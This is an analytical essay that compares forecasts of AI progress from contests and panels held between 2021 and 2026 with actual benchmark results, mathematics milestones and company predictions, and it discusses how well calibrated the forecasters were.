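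The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better still. Hypermind's contestants could also revise their forecasts, and they had until 14 August 2022, a month longer. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. In July, when their median for MMLU was 72.5%, Steinhardt wrote that it looked too low. He estimated that just combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla would have given 74.2%.

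Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had expected gains from better step-by-step reasoning and possibly from larger and better-trained models. He later attributed about eight points of the improvement to training on worked solutions and another nine to a larger and better-trained model. He had overlooked the benefit of more training data, which he put at two points. The forecast was therefore not just luck, although his breakdown is an estimate because OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

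This is encouraging but weak evidence that forecasters can correct themselves within a year. Steinhardt points out that it rests on two results. Results near the middle of a forecast can come from good calibration or from ranges that are much too wide. He was also forecasting only one year ahead, just after a breakthrough had made the state of the field clear. His success therefore doesn't show that he could have foreseen the breakthrough itself, which he had failed to do in 2021.

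The accuracy of a forecast can depend heavily on which results count. A few weeks after the 2023 deadline, another paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Counting it would have raised the result by almost 15 points, but readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether it should count, since people who enter these competitions aren't allowed to use calculators.

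### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was already under way when Minerva appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, biological threats or dangers to humanity in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the contest worked. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the contest. They could win money for accuracy, for persuasive arguments and for predicting what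 the other participants would say.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (this higher total seems to count each date separately). The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
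|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first three rows, the figure is presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Both groups' forecasts were too low every time. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on each question, and their 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a miss.

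Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance to MATH scores above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time those first forecasts were due. They later raised their figures, and during the discussions one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the final forecasts were still too low.

A participant in both contests wrote afterwards that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other contestants were forecasting a result that OpenAI already had.

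### Gold at the Olympiad

The least expected result was the gold medal in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems for the best school-age mathematicians from each country, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions.

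An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet access or other tools. Three former medallists marked its proofs, so the result was less official than Google's, but both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

This milestone comes closest to the popular story of a decade shrinking to a few years. Before Minerva, the crowd on Metaculus expected an AI gold medal in about ten years. Just after Minerva, it expected one in about seven, but the medal came in three.

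### Costs, climate and overall accuracy

Participants also misjudged how much companies would spend on training. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive run up to 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $65 million. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, in Astral Codex Ten, cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, nearly double the superforecasters' figure with more than a year left in the forecast period. For 2030, Ajeya reports, both groups predicted that the largest run would cost only about $100 million to $180 million.

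The experts had started with much higher figures for 2030 but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, which moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. Those who argued for low figures said that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that recent growth could not last and that large companies were cutting costs.

The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not expect too little of technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

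This helps to explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate over all 38 questions, even though the experts had done clearly better on AI. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

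On average, individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Neither expertise nor a good forecasting record was enough to beat them. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules would have done badly on the MATH benchmark in 2022, where predicting no change meant predicting a score of 7%.

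The label "domain expert" may also mislead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander reprints, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but met only a small fraction of the participants. Many of the experts had published on the risks of a technology but had not built it. About half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take dramatic change seriously, which would have helped them on the AI questions.

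### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A third contest covered far more than the few famous benchmarks discussed so far. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI from Metaculus, and the questions also ran on Hypermind. Open Philanthropy lists four themes for the project, which are hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact. It also lists a $121,124 contract with Hypermind for the work.

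Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto looked at where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. Over all the questions together, the true values were spread evenly across the crowd's forecasts, as would be expected if the crowd had no general bias.

But this balance came from errors in opposite directions. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks, while it had overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of AI papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies. The difference between benchmarks and the rest was too large to be due to chance.

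Prieto suggests that AI may have been improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind, but doubts that the other measures are very informative about AI. Several hardware questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the kind of chips used for AI. The number of new papers in a six-month period can depend on when conference deadlines fall.

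Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress in chips and supercomputers, while participants in the other tournament expected too little spending on AI training. These errors are compatible, since a company can train a much larger model on ordinary chips by buying more of them. Forecasters therefore misjudged the inputs to AI progress as well as underestimating benchmark scores.

The crowd was not especially skilled on these questions. About 70% of its forecasts did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site. Questions that took longer to resolve were no harder to forecast than short ones. When the crowd overestimated, it tended to be badly wrong.

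Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Top forecasters and AI safety specialists answered an earlier set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, and Prieto found no bias in the 34 that had resolved. Most of the questions in the later tournament came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they are poor evidence about the period that followed.

### How much a few related questions can prove

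If each group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is treated as a single forecaster, the chance that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do as badly on four unrelated questions is about 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. These figures come from Fisher's method, a standard way to combine probabilities. Simply multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which exaggerates how badly they did, because a product of four ordinary probabilities is small even when nothing is wrong with the forecasts. For example, four results exactly at the median give 1 in 16.

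On these figures, the superforecasters were very probably miscalibrated about AI benchmarks, while the experts may just have been unlucky. But the calculation assumes that the four questions are independent, and AI milestones rarely are. If the questions were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and its surprise would be roughly the average in the table, about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. The true figures are somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence.

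Another problem is that the Olympiad question asked *when* AI would win gold, so it could be resolved by mid-2025 only if AI won early. If AI had failed that summer, the question would have stayed open and would not have counted in the forecasters' favour. Without this question, Fisher's method gives 4% for the superforecasters and 28% for the experts.

The contests' results can't simply be added up, because several of the misses are the same surprise counted more than once. The MATH and MMLU benchmarks appeared in both Hypermind rounds and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and a few models, chiefly Minerva, Chinchilla and GPT-4, set the early records. Some of the same people also took part in more than one contest.

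The low starting scores also made upward surprises more likely. The starting score on MATH was 7%, and the crowd forecast 12.7%, which could be at most 12.7 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Contestants should have given their forecasts a long upper tail, especially as few people had yet tried to do well on the test. There was also a precedent for a rapid rise, as scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7% to 49% within a year.

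The Metaculus tournament does the most to address these problems because it had many more questions, on images as well as text, and its benchmark forecasts were also too low. Together the contests are good evidence that forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated benchmark progress, above all in language and mathematics, but much weaker evidence of how large the error was in general. Because their errors are correlated, such forecasts tend to be wrong at the same time, which is a problem for anyone who has to plan around them.

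Accuracy on these questions also does little to settle the larger arguments about AI. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

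The institute has since set up a standing panel that forecasts AI progress, and the next group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

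## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 compared with results

The contests of 2021 and 2022 closed before ChatGPT came out. People who made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 had watched chatbots spread and reasoning models appear, and many knew that the earlier forecasts had been too low. Some still greatly underestimated progress, but others now overestimated it.

Around New Year 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers what AI would achieve by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI scored the answers a year later. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) lists the questions. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results.

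In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its early chapters with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Language models surprised us* and now works at METR, gave up a forecast seven weeks after making it, and explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

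The table compares these forecasts with the results. It also includes one forecast from a survey of AI researchers and one from a company leader. Figures for groups are medians.

| Forecaster | Made | Question | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Same | Same | SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
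| Same | Same | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Same | Same | FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Same | Same | RE-Bench (AI research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI researchers | Dec 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Too fast, as most people read it |
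| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Overall pace | 100% of the scenario | About 65%, later about 75% | Too fast |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | Too slow |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LEAP experts | Aug to Sept 2025 | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in September 2026 | Too slow |
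| LEAP experts | Nov to Dec 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Withdrawn as too slow |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |

### The AI Digest survey

The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they already followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 had put it at 2047. A group like this was especially likely to overestimate AI progress.

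The survey's benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast was within a point of the best score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The forecast was also nearly exact for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering where a score of 1 means matching a human expert's solution, although the result covers only five of the seven problems. Respondents were 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. But its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't strictly comparable.

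The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined median of 40% fell between the two. Those who answered after the announcement had also started from a higher score than the roughly 19% that Epoch AI found when it tested o3 itself.

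The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave all respondents an outdated starting point of 35%. AI Digest learned only later that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's earlier model o1.

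Respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. They pointed out that companies were training their models to do well on it, and that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI accepts these arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped at 81%. Probably only 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, and the models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems. The starting point may again be part of the explanation. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but by AI Digest's account the model had five attempts at each problem. The best single-attempt score that December was 62%, so 81% was a large gain for one year.

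Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These ranges were far better than the Hypermind crowd's, which missed both language benchmarks in 2022. But only about 130 to 150 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been the more careful respondents.

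People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters, but were no more accurate. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at everything, if one of them doubts that benchmarks measure what jobs require.

The crowd was less accurate about dangerous capabilities. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models "high" for its ability to help make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard. AI Digest had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025.

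### The expert panel

LEAP has 339 experts, including prominent computer scientists and economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. In summer 2025 the median expert predicted a best FrontierMath score of 31% at the end of that year, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters gave similar figures, while the public expected 27%, 38% and 50% for the same dates.

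The first result, 40.7%, was only a mild surprise, because the typical expert had given a one in four chance to a score above 41.3%. The next result was a larger surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given only a one in four chance to a score above 93% at the end of 2030, so AI passed that level more than four years early.

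Even experts who expected rapid progress underestimated its pace. One noted that MATH benchmark scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and concluded that a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028. At the other extreme, a mathematician on the panel doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

The programming forecast proved too low even sooner. The panel forecast scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The institute's summary gives no median for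 superforecasters or the public, but reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

The experts' forecast of 14% was clearly too low, but only by three problems. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the hard section then contained just 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, the forecast amounted to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A jump of a few problems on such a short test is weak evidence about programming in general.

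Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the 80% time horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their medians for the end of 2026 as 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With seven months of the year left, this already exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two.

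The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours was reasonable given what they knew. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 213 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours would reach 3.4 hours on 31 December. The forecast was wrong because one new measurement doubled the starting point.

The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to defend. Even from the old starting point, the same calculation gives an eight-hour horizon in September 2027. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Unless the experts thought a sharp slowdown was likely enough to explain the later date, they applied the trend to the first eight months and largely disregarded it after that.

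### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra started from the same kind of trend. In mid-January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent doublings might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than 40.

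In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If that figure was right, more than half of the doublings Cotra expected for the whole year had already happened. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is barely above the estimate for the previous model, and the upper bound is about 12 times the lower one. At the long-run doubling time, AI would take about two years to progress from the lower bound to the upper.

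Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on what Opus 4.6 had done. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Other AI agents, given very precise instructions, had written programs that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. On 5 March, Cotra concluded that she no longer thought it likely that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

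It may never be possible to score either forecast properly, because METR's tasks do not give reliable results above 16 hours. Cotra also suspects that METR's measure stops being meaningful for very long tasks. A month-long software project consists largely of shorter jobs that a team can divide, unlike fixing a single bug, which several people can't usefully share. If AI agents could divide projects this way, an agent that reliably handled two-week jobs might be able to work on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, since splitting a large project cleanly can itself take months.

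In January, Cotra had also made ten less technical forecasts. They covered five tasks that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives Cotra's scores as of mid-August. Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. Cotra could find no AI that had organised a child's birthday party by itself, and a coherent four-minute film still seemed just out of reach. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed one, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

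Cotra judged from this that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the probabilities look sound, since they imply that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had completed roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Cotra had also chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

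### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with the results and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments that take 12 months in the scenario take about 18 in reality. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%, a rate at which the same developments take 16 months.

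Progress varied widely between measures. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of it. AI was also speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed, which the authors now attribute mainly to having overestimated the effect at the start. Progress on the 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

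The scenario's authors graded it themselves, so they had an interest in the result, and they had to choose how to combine dozens of predictions. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, a less flattering result than the alternatives. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, but they considered these worse measures.

*AI 2027* described the course its authors thought most likely, which tends to be faster than the median forecast because delays can last much longer than any head start. The scenario has AI fully automating coding in 2027, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for this was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A reader who took the scenario for a median forecast would have judged its authors' views too harshly.

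Some individuals also forecast too high. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecast that AI would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by December, which was about ten points too high.

Company leaders made the most widely quoted forecasts. Speaking about jobs on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought the world was three to six months away from a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

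Amodei did not say whose code his forecast covered. Fortune (2025) took it to mean all code, which is the natural reading of a remark about the whole profession. The best available figure covers only Anthropic, which said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the same share.

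If Amodei meant Anthropic alone, the forecast was at most a year late, and perhaps less, because the share may have passed 90% before September 2026. If he meant the whole industry, 90% was very probably far too high for September 2025, because few companies use AI as heavily as one that makes it. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much of programmers' work AI has taken over, because it leaves out the decisions he expected people to keep making.

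AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site is anonymous and uses language models to check its verdicts, so its grades are weak evidence, though Musk's forecast at least is easy to judge.

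A larger claim that Amodei made at the same event is still open. He was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years, so by March 2029 at the latest, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any job that a person can do remotely. LEAP's experts were much more doubtful. On average, they gave a 23% chance to the 2030 scenario closest to what company leaders were predicting.

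### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors of the period were in research mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of this rank. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 survey's answer of about 2050, although AI had improved a great deal in between.

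Other forecasters expected it sooner, though still years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked about an easier milestone, in which AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies even odds in about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2030, with a quarter putting it at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

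The doubters on the panel pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. They thought another solution would need original concepts, whereas AI had only combined known techniques. Some also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which would make an award by 2027 almost impossible even if AI found a proof. The optimists cited the Olympiad gold medals and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes.

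In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium Prize Problem, on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), also requires publication in a journal. Its median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035.

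AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also made with extensive help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

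On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

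AI therefore reached in 21 months a milestone that researchers had expected to take about 30 years. The forecast was too slow even if people deserve credit for the idea behind OpenAI's proof, because AI agents carried out the proof and the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks. Disputes about credit matter more for the Metaculus question that requires AI to work independently.

LEAP's experts are easier to defend, because one event to which they gave a 10% chance does not prove them badly calibrated. But they had also underestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath, and both errors probably came from the belief that AI would struggle with advanced mathematics. DeepMind's forecast was closer than either group's. Its 18-month window ended in July 2026, two months before a different company found the solution.

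Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. Mathematicians also changed how they worked within months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted the change. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

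### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared many of these forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that things the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

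Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everybody underestimated the pace of progress supports him against those critics. But he openly admits his own misses, such as giving only a 7% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Of five formal forecasts he graded, three fell within his ranges and two were much too slow.

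Todd seems to have misdated one of his forecasts. He says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which would be 62 points below the actual 94%. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably for 2025. In that case his forecast was about nine points too low, much like those of the other panellists.

His selection also favours the conclusion. Four of the nine forecasts in the table above that were too slow, or look likely to be, are about mathematics, where AI did unusually well. Several of the forecast dates also have not arrived yet, which tilts the count towards forecasts that were too slow, as in the early grading of the 2016 survey. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its benchmark questions came due on the same day. Its crowd forecasts were too low on two questions, too high on one and about right on two.

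LEAP gives little support to Todd's claim that superforecasters were among the worst. Their forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems were about the same as the experts'. Their time-horizon forecasts were slightly higher, and they expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did. The public does fit his description, with the lowest forecasts for both FrontierMath and the time horizon.

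Todd is right about academic researchers and about LEAP's panellists, at least in mathematics and programming, and these are the people governments are most likely to consult. He is wrong about the AI Digest respondents, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 were not consistently too high or too low. His rule about company leaders fits Amodei's forecast only if "the code" means Anthropic's own, and it doesn't fit Musk's. Since Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, the leaders' forecasts for 2027 and later will be a fairer test.

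## Autumn 2026: is AI progress speeding up?

In the debate of autumn 2026, acceleration means that doubling times are getting shorter. Steady exponential growth doesn't meet that definition, though it can feel like acceleration because each doubling adds more than the last. If doubling times are getting shorter, anyone who extrapolates the old rate will again underestimate the pace of progress. The main evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, and the main evidence against it from records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google.

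### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a measure of pace

By 2026 the best models had outgrown most of METR's tasks, so METR turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The method gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

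A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale.

However, only the benchmarks determine the size of an index point. Gaining ten points near the top of the scale may take more or less real improvement than gaining ten near the bottom. A steeper line could mean that progress is faster, or only that points are easier to gain in that part of the scale.

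The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If every ten points doubled the horizon, a gain of 15 points a year would double it every eight months, and a gain of 30 points a year would double it every four.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. A small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

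The team saw training compute, staff numbers, measures from several stages of training, and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not ask to try those models itself. The team also learned when each model became available to most employees. This date is more informative than the public launch because a model can help build its successor before outsiders know it exists.

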